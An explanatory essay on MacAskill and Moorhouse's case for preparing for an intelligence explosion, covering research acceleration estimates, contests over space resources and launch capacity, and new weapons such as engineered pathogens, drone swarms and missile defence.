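# William MacAskill on space resources, new weapons and governance after an intelligence explosion

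## Why MacAskill and Moorhouse say preparation cannot wait

An intelligence explosion is a period in which AI does most AI research and the total capability of AI grows far faster than human research effort ever has. People who take the prospect seriously have mostly worried about alignment, meaning whether the resulting systems' goals would fit what developers or users intend. William MacAskill, a philosopher and co-founder of the effective altruism movement, and the researcher Fin Moorhouse ask what else such a period would bring. Both work at Forethought, a research organisation that studies how to prepare for very advanced AI. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), they argue that AI could compress a century of technological progress into a decade, and that existing institutions would then face hard-to-reverse decisions faster than they can make them.

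To convey the pace, MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the events of 1925 to 2025 happening ten times as fast. The Manhattan Project starts in October 1926, and the bomb falls on Hiroshima three months later. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours. The speedup matters because it is uneven. People still think, argue and learn at the old speed, and regulators and legislatures keep their timetables. The effect is the same as if technology had kept its normal pace while everyone was awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. Robert F. Kennedy, who took part in the real missile crisis, wrote that a decision made within 24 hours would have been quite different and much riskier.

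### From AI research to factories

Once AI systems can do the work of researchers at AI companies, they can find better algorithms and so build better systems, which can repeat the process without more chips. MacAskill and Moorhouse call this a software feedback loop and think there is a roughly even chance that it would make progress accelerate. Most inventions never start such a loop. The Xerox 914 copier of 1959 saved Xerox's engineers trips to the library and so sped up work on the next copier, but the effect died out almost at once. For progress to accelerate, each doubling of research effort must at least double the software's performance, many times in a row.

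The argument does not rely on the loop, however. In early 2025 the cost of running a model of a given ability was falling about tenfold a year, and the computing power available for running models was growing about 2.5-fold a year. Together these trends would let the number of AI workers of fixed ability grow 25-fold a year, while the number of human researchers grows by about 4%. MacAskill and Moorhouse describe the first rate as 600 times faster, which is 2,400% divided by 4%. Comparing doubling times (eleven weeks against almost eighteen years) gives a ratio of about 80, but nothing later in the argument depends on which ratio is used.

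Applying this supply of thinking to other fields leads to a technology explosion, a large and sustained rise in the rate of technological progress. Progress would be fastest in mathematics, computer science and computational biology, and slower in drug development and particle physics, which need slow or expensive experiments.

Better robots would then set off an industrial explosion, in which robots and AI build more factories and robots with little human labour. Until now, extra machines have needed people to work with them, so the supply of people has limited output. If automated factories could reproduce themselves every two years and spent three quarters of their capacity on doing so, their number would double about every two and a half years. A $100,000 robot that worked five times the hours of a $50,000 employee would do $250,000 worth of work a year, cost perhaps $25,000 a year to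 run, and pay for itself in under six months. Both calculations assume robots that can do the whole job, but in March 2025 MacAskill and Moorhouse compared the dexterity of general-purpose robots to that of an extremely drunk person.

### How much research makes a century

The central estimate concerns the middle link: how much more research it would take to get a century of progress in ten years. MacAskill and Moorhouse borrow a standard model from growth economics, in which the growth rate of technology is

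g = α × S^λ ÷ A^β

where S is research effort, A is the level of technology already reached and α is a constant. The exponents stand for two kinds of diminishing returns. Economists call the one that β measures "fishing out": people find the easy ideas first, so each further advance takes more work. The exponent λ measures "stepping on toes": researchers working at the same time duplicate one another, so that a hundred times the effort in a single year achieves only about thirty times as much. Following estimates by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, the authors set λ at 0.75 and β at 2.4.

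With research effort growing at 4% a year, the model gives productivity growth of 1.25%. To make productivity grow ten times faster, research effort must first jump 21.5-fold, because 21.5 to the power of 0.75 is ten. It must then grow by 40% a year instead of 4%, because new ideas get harder to find. Over ten years, that growth multiplies research effort by another 29, for a total increase of about 620-fold. In reality effort doesn't jump instantly, so it has to double roughly every year, which multiplies it by about a thousand over the decade.

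MacAskill and Moorhouse compare this requirement with two scenarios for the decade after parity, the point at which AI contributes as much research as all human researchers combined.

| Growth over ten years | Conservative | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power for training | none | 1,000-fold |
| Efficiency of algorithms | 10,000-fold | 10 million-fold |
| Computing power for running models | 1,000-fold | 10,000-fold |
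| AI research effort | 10 million-fold | 100 trillion-fold |

In the conservative scenario, the largest training runs have already reached the limits of the power supply and no software feedback loop starts. Research effort still grows ten million-fold, which in the model produces a fiftyfold rise in productivity, or more than 300 years of progress at the old pace. (The paper later gives ten billion-fold for what looks like the same scenario, but the 300-year figure is based on ten million-fold.) The exponents hardly affect the conclusion, since even with λ as low as 0.5, the required increase in research effort rises only to about 2,900-fold.

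The form of the equation matters much more, because it treats research as pure thought. Real research also needs laboratories, pilot plants and trials that nobody can speed up, and extra thinking adds less and less while those stay fixed. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept this but reply that overall progress is an average across fields, so mathematics and simulation-heavy biology could supply a century's worth even if medicine made no progress. They add that if experiments were the bottleneck, it would make sense to spend the equivalent of millions of years of labour on choosing the best ones and analysing the results. AI researchers could also train for far longer than a human lifetime and be expert in many fields at once.

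MacAskill and Moorhouse also estimate how much a shortage of equipment and physical labour would hold research back. If thinking has a weight of 70% in research, and equipment and physical labour have a combined weight of 30% and do not grow at all, the same two steps come to about 7,400-fold. They allow for 10,000-fold, which the conservative scenario exceeds by a factor of a thousand.

That calculation assumes that thinking can replace equipment without limit, which is the point in dispute. In a footnote, MacAskill and Moorhouse try a harsher model, in which extra researchers eventually can do little except wait for experiments that must run one after another. In that model, a ten million-fold increase in researchers raises technological growth from 1.5% to 19.6% a year. That is above the 15% needed for a century of progress in a decade, but the model does not include fishing out. On these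 assumptions, they write, "the case no longer seems clear". Another footnote weakens the point about averages: a sector that becomes very productive can shrink as a share of the economy, which makes overall growth depend more on slower sectors. They still judge a century of progress in a decade more likely than not. Whether they are right depends mainly on how far clever design can replace waiting for experiments, which cannot be determined from growth models.

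### The pace of AI research in late 2026

This arithmetic does not establish when parity will arrive. The PDF of *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* calls it fairly likely "within the coming years", while the web version gives "the coming decade or two". MacAskill told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, that he took seriously the idea of human-level AI within three to five years. Benchmark evidence in early 2025 showed that the length of machine-learning tasks AI could complete was doubling about every seven months, a trend that pointed to month-long tasks within three to six years.

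Better evidence now exists on the first link in the chain, AI's acceleration of AI research. It comes from *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, an outside evaluator of AI models. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR's team spent 11 weeks examining internal performance data, computing and staffing figures, and staff surveys, and interviewed roughly 15 employees. METR estimates that Anthropic's models are improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. It tentatively credits AI assistance with about 80% of the current acceleration.

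The estimate is uncertain. Lorica notes that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot retrace the reasoning. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that measurement is also getting harder for publicly available models.

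A one-off gain like the photocopier's could also double the pace once and then stop. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) works out that if the acceleration instead compounds, a naive extrapolation reaches superintelligence (AI much more capable than the best humans at nearly every cognitive task) within a year. Mowshowitz (2026) stresses in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. But Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher giving a personal opinion with which some colleagues disagree, argues that if work other than coding is a strict bottleneck, faster coding can raise output only up to a ceiling. If a researcher spends half their time on such work, even instant coding would at most double their output.

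So the feedback that MacAskill and Moorhouse left out of their conservative scenario has probably begun, at least in one company and on tasks with clear answers. The harder part of their argument concerns laboratories, drug trials and factories, and METR's figure is no evidence about those.

### What counts as a grand challenge

MacAskill and Moorhouse use the term "grand challenge" for a development whose handling changes the expected value of the future by at least one part in a thousand. They measure that value on a scale from immediate, painless human extinction to a civilisation in which everyone is perfectly moral and works together for the best outcome. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* lists ten grand challenges, including AI takeover, new weapons, the concentration of power, the treatment of digital minds and the seizure of space resources.

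The older concept of existential risk is narrower than that of a grand challenge. The philosopher Toby Ord defines an existential risk as one that threatens to destroy humanity's long-term potential. A regime that permanently seized 1% of all resources would leave that potential largely intact, but if value is proportional to resources, a one-in-ten chance of such a seizure is enough to count as a grand challenge. The newer concept is also probabilistic, so a stable world dictatorship qualifies even if a successful revolt remains possible but very unlikely. It doesn't require concern for the distant future, because one can apply the same test to the next few decades. However, the threshold is so low that a great many problems meet it, and it gives no way to decide which to work on first.

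### Leaving the rest to superintelligence

Many of these challenges would arise only after superintelligence exists, so a serious objection to the paper is that alignment is the only thing worth working on now. On this view, a badly misaligned superintelligence would take over and the other problems would not matter, while an aligned one would solve them better than anyone could today.

MacAskill and Moorhouse agree that work on some problems can wait. Someone who searches for new drugs by hand today gains only a few years' head start on AI, which will do it faster. Nanotechnology and techniques for reshaping human preferences will probably come late in the technology explosion, so work on them can mostly wait too, though MacAskill and Moorhouse would still like a few people to build up expertise.

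MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that other challenges will arrive too early to leave to superintelligence. People who already hold power could use moderately capable AI to take over a country or a company. This is easier than a takeover by AI alone, so it is likely to happen sooner. Superintelligence could not then reverse the takeover, because the people who seized power would control it. This is the most convincing part of the reply, since it holds even if alignment succeeds completely.

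Other opportunities close early. Treaties take years to negotiate. Officials serve for years, so the people in charge during an intelligence explosion may have been chosen well before it. The next round of space law may set lasting precedents. Rivals will agree to share power only while they don't know who will win.

Early work can also change who gets help from advanced AI, when they get it, and what kind of help they get. Procurement and privacy rules may keep the best systems out of government offices at the critical moment, and officials can revise those rules now. Developers can decide whether an AI adviser flatters a politician or pushes back. MacAskill gave a further reason in the 80,000 Hours interview. He sees indifference to what is right as a greater danger than ignorance of it, and better advice does little for a decision-maker who does not want it. He compared the problem with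 factory farming, where information about animal suffering is easy to find and most people choose not to look.

One critic who discussed the paper online put the chance of takeover at about 90% if anyone builds superintelligence, and argued that nobody had shown alignment to be possible even in principle. On that view, the other challenges hardly ever arise, and the only sensible policy is a global moratorium. Moorhouse replied that someone who puts the chance of takeover at 60% should value work against takeover 60 times as highly as someone who puts it at 1%, but should still value work on everything else about 0.4 times as highly (40 divided by 99). At the critic's 90%, the second figure falls to about 0.1, so the other work still has some value. The critic responded that a moratorium would make that work redundant, but allowed that the moratorium might one day end and the other problems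 would then become relevant. Preparation would therefore still be needed, but later. MacAskill later described takeover risk as "high, but not extremely high (e.g. 1%-40%)", in a passage quoted in *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In that range, preparation keeps most of its value.

The same critic made a stronger objection to the advice on timing. The paper recommends getting helpful superintelligence earlier, and even suggests starting the intelligence explosion sooner so that its peak is less steep. Companies could read either suggestion as permission to go faster, and nobody knows the threshold at which AI research begins to accelerate itself. The authors' side replied that the emphasis is on "helpful", that they do not want to speed up frontier AI in general, and that it would be reckless to trigger a software feedback loop by accident. The paper proposes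 ways to slow the explosion, such as mandatory testing before release, but never discusses a moratorium. The reply conceded that the paper should perhaps have emphasized the option of a pause more.

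## Seizing resources in the Solar System and beyond

Once robots can build more robots, energy, raw materials and sites limit production, rather than the supply of workers. Almost all of these resources lie beyond Earth. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes two ways a country or company could turn a brief technological lead into lasting control of them, first within the Solar System and then among other stars.

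### A lead that becomes territory

Technological leads usually fade, because rivals copy or steal what the leader invented. Nobody can copy a piece of land that someone else holds. MacAskill and Moorhouse take Russia as their example. Partly thanks to better military technology, a modest regional tsardom of the mid-1500s became an empire by 1900, and they put the growth in its territory at 50-fold. Despite the upheavals in between, they argue, the modern state remains powerful largely because of the land it inherited. (The multiple depends on the starting date. Moscow already ruled nearly three million square kilometres by the mid-1500s, which makes the growth about eightfold. Fiftyfold fits a start in the 1460s.)

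However, land alone did not make Russia dominant. Russia has about an eighth of the world's land outside Antarctica but produces only around 2% of the world's output, because land has needed people to work it. An industrial explosion would remove that need. Russia also had to fight for much of its territory, whereas asteroids have no inhabitants. By taking resources in space, a country could come to dominate all others without military action and without making anyone poorer in absolute terms, so its rivals might never see an obvious moment to resist.

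The Sun emits about 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts, of which Earth intercepts about one part in 2.2 billion. (The paper gives "two-billionths", which is more than four times too high if read literally; it presumably means one two-billionth.) Humanity uses about 2 × 10¹³ watts. Collectors in space that caught 0.1% of the Sun's output and turned a tenth of it into useful work would supply 3.8 × 10²² watts, almost two billion times present use. The paper's figure of more than a billionfold is therefore right. Catching all the sunlight that reaches Earth would raise energy use only about 10,000-fold.

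Gravity would favor whoever first built industry in space. Lifting a kilogram from Earth's surface into low orbit takes about 32 megajoules before any losses, while escaping from the Moon takes about 2.8. An industry that already had mines and factories off Earth could expand without lifting more material from Earth, which every later arrival would still have to do.

Growth in space would also compound. Jordan Stone, a researcher in space governance, has studied how someone might build a Dyson swarm, a vast number of solar collectors in orbit around the Sun. The first collectors power the mining that supplies material for the next ones. Stone started from a published plan in which miners extract 99% of the material in the last four years of a 31-year programme. He estimates that someone who started four years late would have to invest about 80 times as much as the leader originally did to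 catch up, for example $40 billion against $500 million. The leader could also place collectors closer to the Sun and shade everyone else's. It might pass off the early stages as ordinary asteroid mining, though Stone thinks this has only about a 20% chance of working, and not for long.

These numbers are uncertain, and Stone concedes that the estimate of 20 to 60 years for a full swarm is subjective. A critic calculated that a billion-kilogram colony doubling every month could take apart a planet the size of Mercury in about four years, since that needs only about 47 doublings. The critic also questioned the idea of a lone winner, because if waiting a year means losing, nobody who has the technology will wait. A decisive gap therefore needs another cause, such as secrecy or sole access to cheap launches.

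### Probes to other stars

MacAskill and Moorhouse think settlement of other star systems could follow soon after the first off-world industry. The first ships would need to carry only information and enough machinery to start building, not people. At the density of DNA, two grams of storage could hold the synaptic maps of a million human brains and the genomes of 10,000 species. An acorn weighs about as much as a paperclip and contains what it needs to start an oak forest, and MacAskill and Moorhouse see no obvious reason why a "seed" for a civilisation must weigh more than about ten grams.

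About 10 billion galaxies lie within reach, each with around 100 billion stars. The paper therefore considers 10 billion probes of one kilogram each, or one per galaxy, travelling at 99% of the speed of light. The energy of motion of one probe is

E = (γ − 1) × m × c²

where m is its mass, c is the speed of light and γ, the relativistic correction, is about 7.09 at that speed. This comes to 5.5 × 10¹⁷ joules, or nearly eight hours of humanity's present energy use. All 10 billion probes need 5.5 × 10²⁷ joules, which the Sun emits in 14 seconds. The collectors described above would gather that much in about 40 hours.

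This is a minimum, and it covers only the acceleration. To stop at its destination, even a spacecraft with a perfect engine that turned all its fuel into light would have to start braking with 14 times the mass it delivered. That raises the total to more than three minutes of the Sun's output. Real engines would be much less efficient, and at such speeds a grain of dust can destroy a spacecraft. But even if 99.9% of the energy were wasted, the total would be less than two and a half days of the Sun's output, so a lack of energy is unlikely to prevent settlement.

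Starting first gives a strong advantage in reaching nearby stars but a weak one in reaching other galaxies, unless the first mover can also stop others from leaving. The probes could reach the ten nearest star systems in around a decade, and a rival who set off a year later could not catch them because nothing travels faster than light. Over longer distances, speed matters more than the starting date. A rival who left a year later at almost the speed of light would overtake a probe travelling at 99% of it after about 99 light-years. The Andromeda galaxy is 2.5 million light-years away, so a probe travelling there at 99.9% of light speed could leave 22,000 years after one travelling at 99% and still arrive first, though it would need 3.5 times the energy.

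MacAskill and Moorhouse think that settled star systems favour defence, meaning that holding one takes far fewer resources than conquering it. Great distances slow trade and communication, which leaves less reason to attack, and they make attacks take more resources. A defender could also surround its system with dust, which would almost certainly destroy anything that arrived near light speed. If this is right, the first allocation of stars would last for as long as the first settlers wanted. Borders move on Earth because rising powers take land from declining ones, but a rival of similar strength could not take a star system from a defender able to hold off an attacker several times its size.

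The support for this is thin. It consists of a footnote in which the authors write that they know of no "canonical discussion" of the question and that popular portrayals suggest the opposite. As a historical parallel, they speculate that South America has had relatively few wars between states because its terrain is hard to cross. Stone also leans towards defence, and guesses that a defender would need only a fifth of the attacker's resources once both had a Dyson swarm. An attacker 100 light-years away would have to wait 200 years to learn whether its strike had worked, and the defender could rebuild in the meantime. But Stone expects attackers to have the advantage in the first decades after arrival, when a settlement has no dust cloud and few defences. A second wave of probes close behind the first might then take the system, so even on this view the first allocation becomes permanent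 only after an early period in which it can be contested.

### Whether dominance needs space at all

Tom Davidson, who works with MacAskill and Moorhouse at Forethought, doubts that space adds much to the danger. He guesses that Earth has room for so much growth that a leader could gain a decisive advantage over everyone else without leaving the planet.

A toy model in a footnote to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* shows how. Suppose that output at time t is e^(t²), so that growth keeps speeding up, and that a leader is one period ahead on the same curve. The ratio between the leader's output and the follower's is then

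e^((t+1)²) ÷ e^(t²) = e^(2t+1)

which is about 20 at t = 1 and about 150 at t = 2. With ordinary exponential growth, e^t, the ratio would stay at 2.7 for ever. The follower is always exactly one period behind, but each period brings more growth than the last.

The model also provides a check on Davidson's guess. If one unit of output represents humanity's present energy use, and output rises in proportion to energy use, the leader reaches e⁹, or about 8,100 units, at t = 2. That is close to the 10,000-fold limit that sunlight sets on Earth, so growth on the planet could just about produce a lead of 150 to one. After that, the leader's growth must slow, and a follower with comparable resources of its own could catch up about one period later, unless the leader had already used its advantage.

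In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Davidson adds trade and imitation, which the model leaves out. Countries that trade grow as a bloc, so a leader can outgrow the rest only if it starts with more than half of world output. The United States has about a quarter. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the industrial revolution, and Davidson estimates that a similar rise would take the United States to about 70%. No country makes everything it needs, but a leader whose economy might soon double every year could accept a short slump while it replaced its imports.

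Davidson finds imitation the most convincing objection. Most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States, so American AI companies would earn the most by selling their systems' advice to, say, German manufacturers, who would then build the new robots in Germany. A government could forbid such sales only at great cost to its own companies. Davidson concludes that a leading country could probably outgrow the world, but only with a concerted effort to keep its technology from spreading. A commenter on *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* replied that leaks would stop once AI systems did all the sensitive research, since spies would have no human staff to recruit or join. That is plausible for research secrets, but buyers could still take robots apart to copy them.

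In Davidson's account, space matters mainly because it can make an economic lead last. If the United States reached 90% of world output and then ran into the limits of technology, other countries would eventually catch up. But if the United States had meanwhile taken 90% of the Solar System's resources, they could not. This holds even if every country takes only a share proportional to its economy. Davidson leaves open whether a country with 60% of output could take more than 90% of the resources.

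In reply to Davidson, Stone accepts much of this and adds three ways in which space could favour the first mover. The first mover might block others' access to space, reach the best resources early and defend them, or start an industrial explosion there before anyone else. The benefit of the last would come later, when growth on Earth slowed. A country that was behind on Earth could choose this route by investing in space while its rivals competed at home. Stone guesses that the contest on Earth accounts for about 70% of the influence over the long-term future, the contest for the Sun's energy for about 30%, and the race to other stars for almost none, because whoever controlled the Sun's energy could stop others from leaving. Stone is also open to the possibility that the Solar System matters very little.

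Together the two positions suggest that space is not necessary for dominance but could make it permanent. Space could also decide a close contest on Earth, though that depends heavily on whether a leader could stop others from reaching it.

### Blocking the way to orbit

Moorhouse examined one crude method, filling low orbit with debris, in Forethought's *Space Debris and Launch Denial* (2025). The expected number of fatal collisions for a rocket on its way out is

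E = n × σ × v × T

where n is the density of dangerous fragments, σ is the rocket's cross-section, v is the speed of the fragments relative to it and T is the time it spends among them. The chance of getting through is e^(−E). A rocket crosses the debris zone in about eight minutes, and at present E is about 5 × 10⁻⁷, or one loss in two million launches. Satellites face much more danger because they stay in the zone for years. Even after a severe chain reaction of accidental collisions, Moorhouse's pessimistic estimate of E is 0.25. About 78% of rockets would still get through, and each success would cost about 28% more.

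Deliberately released pellets a millimetre across could do far more harm. If E were 10, other countries would need about 15,000 launches for an even chance of getting one rocket through. Moorhouse estimates that reaching that value of E would take about 6,000 tons of pellets, or 40 flights of Starship, the very large reusable rocket that SpaceX is developing. That estimate appears to be ten times too low because of an error in converting kilograms to tons. The note's formula gives 1.7 × 10⁻⁷ collisions per kilogram of pellets, which means about 59,000 tons and nearly 400 flights.

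The correction strengthens Moorhouse's conclusion that debris is a poor way to close off space. Other countries would notice hundreds of suspicious launches, and launch sites are easy targets. Rockets could carry thin outer shields that shatter or vaporise small fragments before they reach the hull. A base on the Moon could launch material more cheaply, but slowing it into low Earth orbit would take three to six months, and loose sand could not be steered. Anyone strong enough to survive the world's response would hardly need the debris. There may be better ways to block access, such as destroying rockets during their ascent. In Forethought's *Could Space Debris Block Access to Outer Space?*, Moorhouse suggests that militaries very likely already study how to do this, since it would also stop ballistic missiles.

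### The American lead in launches

A country could also gain sole access to space by owning almost all the rockets. In November 2026 Forethought released *Space, AI, and US Launch Dominance*, a podcast episode with Davidson and Avi Parrack, a physicist who had worked on space there. They discuss why SpaceX could give the United States around 99% of the world's launch capacity once Starship is flying.

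A rough calculation shows that this is plausible but might not last. As of May 2026, US approvals for Starship's launch sites allowed 145 flights a year. At 150 tons each, those flights could lift about 22,000 tons, eleven times what the world put into orbit in 2024. For that to be 99% of the mass launched worldwide, all other rockets together could lift only about 220 tons. China plans to fly Long March 9, which would carry 150 tons, between 2030 and 2033, and two flights a year would exceed that limit. The United States would then need more flights to keep its 99% share.

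Launch capacity does not guarantee control of space, because rivals could jam or hack American spacecraft, attack them with lasers from the ground or strike the launch sites. Parrack expects the United States to build the ability to dominate space but refrain from using it. Its lead could still grow without force, because frequent flights give engineers more chances to learn and early arrivals can take scarce orbital slots. Davidson and Parrack also discuss whether a lead in space could compensate if China pulled ahead on Earth, the kind of close contest where Stone's argument matters most.

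All of this depends on Starship. By early 2026 it had flown 11 times, and SpaceX had caught returning boosters and reused one, but had not yet caught or reused the upper stage, which must survive temperatures above 1,400°C during reentry. SpaceX aimed to finish development by late 2026, but regular flights are still described as being in the future in the November episode.

Data centres in orbit provide a commercial reason to build this capacity before any industrial explosion. Google has announced a project called Suncatcher, and SpaceX, which now owns the AI company xAI, has applied to US regulators to operate up to a million data-centre satellites. China's Three-Body constellation already has 12 working satellites and has run an AI model in orbit. Parrack led the study of their prospects in Forethought's *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* (2026). In a suitable orbit a solar panel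 yields three to five times as much energy as at a good site on the ground, but someone has to pay to launch it. The study estimates the cost of one gigawatt of computing over five years, assuming lighter equipment in the two cheaper scenarios:

| Reuse of Starship | Launch cost per kilogram | Cost of one gigawatt in orbit |
|---|---|---|
| Booster only | about $250 | $48.2 billion |
| About 10 flights per vehicle | about $100 | $35.0 billion |
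| About 25 flights per vehicle | about $50 | $30.3 billion |

The same gigawatt costs between $36.8 billion and $42.5 billion on Earth, so orbit becomes competitive when launch prices fall to around $100 per kilogram. In early 2026 the price was about $1,500. Cooling is a minor expense, at 2% to 5% of the total. Repairs are a bigger problem, because if 9% of chips fail each year and nobody can replace them, a data centre loses about 38% of its computing power in five years. Slow links between satellites would also probably limit orbital centres to running finished models, at least at first.

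Other analysts are less optimistic about cost. BCG, a consultancy, estimates that orbital data centres currently cost 2.5 to 3 times as much as those on the ground and thinks they are unlikely ever to compete. In *Evaluating Space-Based Data Center Architectures* (2026), NSDPI, a national security institute at the University of Virginia, also expects no cost parity soon but argues that the strategic value of orbital data centres may justify the expense. A listener commenting on Forethought's podcast about the study saw less than a 5% chance of either launch costs of $100 per kilogram or daily Starship flights by 2032.

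Parrack and colleagues expect orbital data centres to matter little before 2030, assuming AI does not transform the economy first. Their slow scenario has about 4 gigawatts in orbit in 2031, and their fast one has up to 100 gigawatts by the end of 2030, which is about half a percent of humanity's current energy use. For the next few years, the energy these projects capture matters less than the rockets, factories and experience SpaceX would gain from them, several years ahead of its nearest competitors.

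## New weapons and new reasons to strike first

Rapid growth might let one country outgrow its rivals or take most of the Solar System without needing to fight them, but it would also let many countries build far more destructive weapons. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse describe how new technology could lead to a global catastrophe, possibly including human extinction, by increasing the destruction people can cause and by giving them new reasons to cause it. They expect the yearly risk of catastrophe to rise significantly and stay high for many years, though they don't give a figure.

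### Engineered pathogens

The Black Death killed a third to a half of Europe's population. MacAskill and Moorhouse think an engineered pathogen could be worse because it might spread faster, resist treatment and kill nearly everyone it infected. A single release could kill most people on Earth unless governments had prepared on a large scale. A technology explosion would also reduce the money and expertise needed to make such a weapon, so more people could attempt it.

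Evidence that AI already has this effect is mixed. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) ran a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Help from the AI models of mid-2025 made no significant difference to whether the novices completed a core set of biology tasks. This is evidence against the idea that a chatbot could already turn a beginner into a competent biologist. However, a trial of this size could miss a moderate effect, the models are more than a year old, and the trial did not test how much AI helps trained scientists.

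Anthropic's assessments give more cause for concern. The company has one risk threshold for AI that could help people make known kinds of chemical or biological weapons and a higher one for novel weapons, which is closer to what MacAskill and Moorhouse fear. In September 2026 it treated Claude Opus 5.5 as having reached the lower threshold. In November it judged that the stronger Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher one. Mowshowitz agreed with that judgement in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) but doubted that such tests would reveal a sudden jump in ability in advance.

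### Drones the size of beetles

Engineers have already built agile winged drones as small as a bumblebee. MacAskill and Moorhouse think a deadly autonomous drone could be the size of a large beetle, and that one for each person on Earth would fit inside one large aircraft hangar. They allow each drone a box of 4 × 4 × 2 centimetres, which they count as 16 cubic centimetres. At that volume, ten billion boxes would take up 160,000 cubic metres, and a hangar of 76 × 180 × 19 metres holds about 260,000.

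But 4 × 4 × 2 is 32 cubic centimetres, so ten billion drones would take up 320,000 cubic metres and would not fit. Drones for the actual population of about 8.2 billion would take up 262,000, about 1% more than the hangar holds even with no gaps between the boxes. The claim is still roughly right, but it is weaker support for the conclusion that someone could build such a force quickly and secretly, because a stockpile that is easy to hide may still need enormous factories. Phone makers ship about 1.2 billion smartphones a year. An industry producing drones at that rate would need almost seven years, so building the force quickly would require an industrial explosion.

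MacAskill and Moorhouse add that drones may favour attack, since a swarm currently costs much less than protection against it. They cite a study by Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe, but in its simple models of ground invasions and cyberattacks, greater investment by both sides favours attack at first and defence later.

Experience in Ukraine suggests that whether drones favour attackers or defenders depends on the target. Against armies, they have so far tended to help whoever is holding ground. The Australian Army Research Centre describes how cheap commercial drones there make it harder to advance by threatening forces on the move. Valery Zaluzhny, Ukraine's former commander-in-chief, considers large-scale manoeuvre warfare of the 20th-century kind "unattainable" for now, according to the website *The world this wiki*.

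Civilians are much easier targets. Choussat (2026) argues that drones that can move through buildings and track people will threaten civilians well before they can hit hardened targets on a battlefield, and that counter-drone technology has limits. Some extremists have already tried to use simpler drones. Paterson and Khalil (2026), in *The ungoverned sky*, report that US law enforcement stopped two such plots in two years, while Australian police arrested seven people over a plot involving a drone loaded with explosives. MacAskill and Moorhouse's claim about attack looks more plausible for mass killing, the danger they have in mind, than for war between armies.

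### Larger arsenals and molecular machines

Between 1925 and the 1980s, the destructive power of the world's explosives grew ten-thousandfold as countries invented and mass-produced nuclear weapons. A much larger industrial base could multiply arsenals again. MacAskill and Moorhouse think even a full-scale war with today's weapons would be unlikely to cause a catastrophic nuclear winter, in which smoke blocks sunlight and crops fail. Climate modellers disagree about this, but few would dispute that arsenals many times larger would make a nuclear winter more likely.

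However, industrial capacity has not determined the size of nuclear arsenals for decades. The world's stockpile has fallen from about 70,000 warheads in 1986 to about 12,000, while the world economy has roughly tripled. Governments would need a reason to build more, such as a rival's missile defence.

Atomically precise manufacturing, which means building objects by guiding how reactive molecules move and join, is more speculative. In principle, such a machine might print computer chips, medicines and devices that remove carbon dioxide from the air. It might also produce the other weapons on the list and new ones, such as self-replicating machines with no natural predators. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that living cells already assemble proteins in this way, so some version must be possible. But cells use a narrow range of ingredients under narrow conditions, which leaves open whether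 anyone could build a general-purpose machine. MacAskill and Moorhouse think most work on nanotechnology can wait.

### Missile defence and the first strike

More powerful weapons do not necessarily lead to more wars. Nuclear-armed states have avoided attacking one another largely because they expect retaliation. Missile defence could weaken that expectation and create a security dilemma, in which a step one state takes to protect itself makes others less safe.

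Suppose a surprise attack destroys 360 of a country's 400 warheads. A defence able to stop 40 warheads would do little against an attack with all 400, but it could stop retaliation with the 40 that survive. Such a defence could therefore be much more useful to a country that strikes first than to one that waits to be attacked. A rival that expected a country to build one might attack before the defence was ready.

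China and Russia have accused the United States of planning for something like this. In January 2025 President Trump ordered a missile defence system, now called Golden Dome, to protect the country from every kind of missile attack, including those by major powers. The *Joint Statement by the People's Republic of China and the Russian Federation* (2025) calls the plan "deeply destabilizing" and warns of a first strike followed by defences that stop "a radically weakened retaliatory strike". In May 2026 the two governments called Golden Dome "a clear threat to strategic stability", as Wang reports in *China and Russia warn US Golden Dome poses ‘clear threat’ to stability*.

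The programme's immediate aims are more modest. General Michael Guetlein, who leads it, said in September 2026 that it would give priority to defending against attacks by "rogue" states and surprise strikes on American leaders, according to the Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026). The first stage, due in 2028, will mainly connect existing defences. The second, due in 2035, would add newer technology such as directed-energy weapons. Twelve contractors have passed ground tests for space-based interceptors, and flight tests will begin in 2027. Protecting leaders could make a crisis safer, since an enemy would gain less from trying to kill them before they could order a response.

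Funding problems could delay all of this. DefenseScoop's *CR not slowing Golden Dome progress, deputy director argues* (2026) describes a dispute over next year's budget. The Pentagon requested $17.1 billion through a special budget procedure and $398 million through ordinary spending. Senators drafting the spending bill criticised that approach and proposed adding $9.4 billion to the ordinary budget instead. Guetlein expects the system to cost $185 billion, while the Congressional Budget Office estimates that a system that does everything in Trump's order would cost $1.2 trillion over 20 years.

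Most of that difference comes from the interceptors in space. SpacePolicyOnline's *CBO Estimates Golden Dome at $1.2 Trillion, Space-Based Interceptors Biggest Cost* (2026) says that engaging just ten long-range missiles launched almost at once would take 7,800 satellites. The satellites must hit the missiles within three to five minutes of launch, so enough of them must always be close by. At $22 million per satellite, the defender would pay about $17 billion for each missile it could engage, and would have to replace the satellites every five years. If an extra missile cost the attacker $200 million, roughly in line with estimates for America's new Sentinel missile, the defender would spend 86 times as much.

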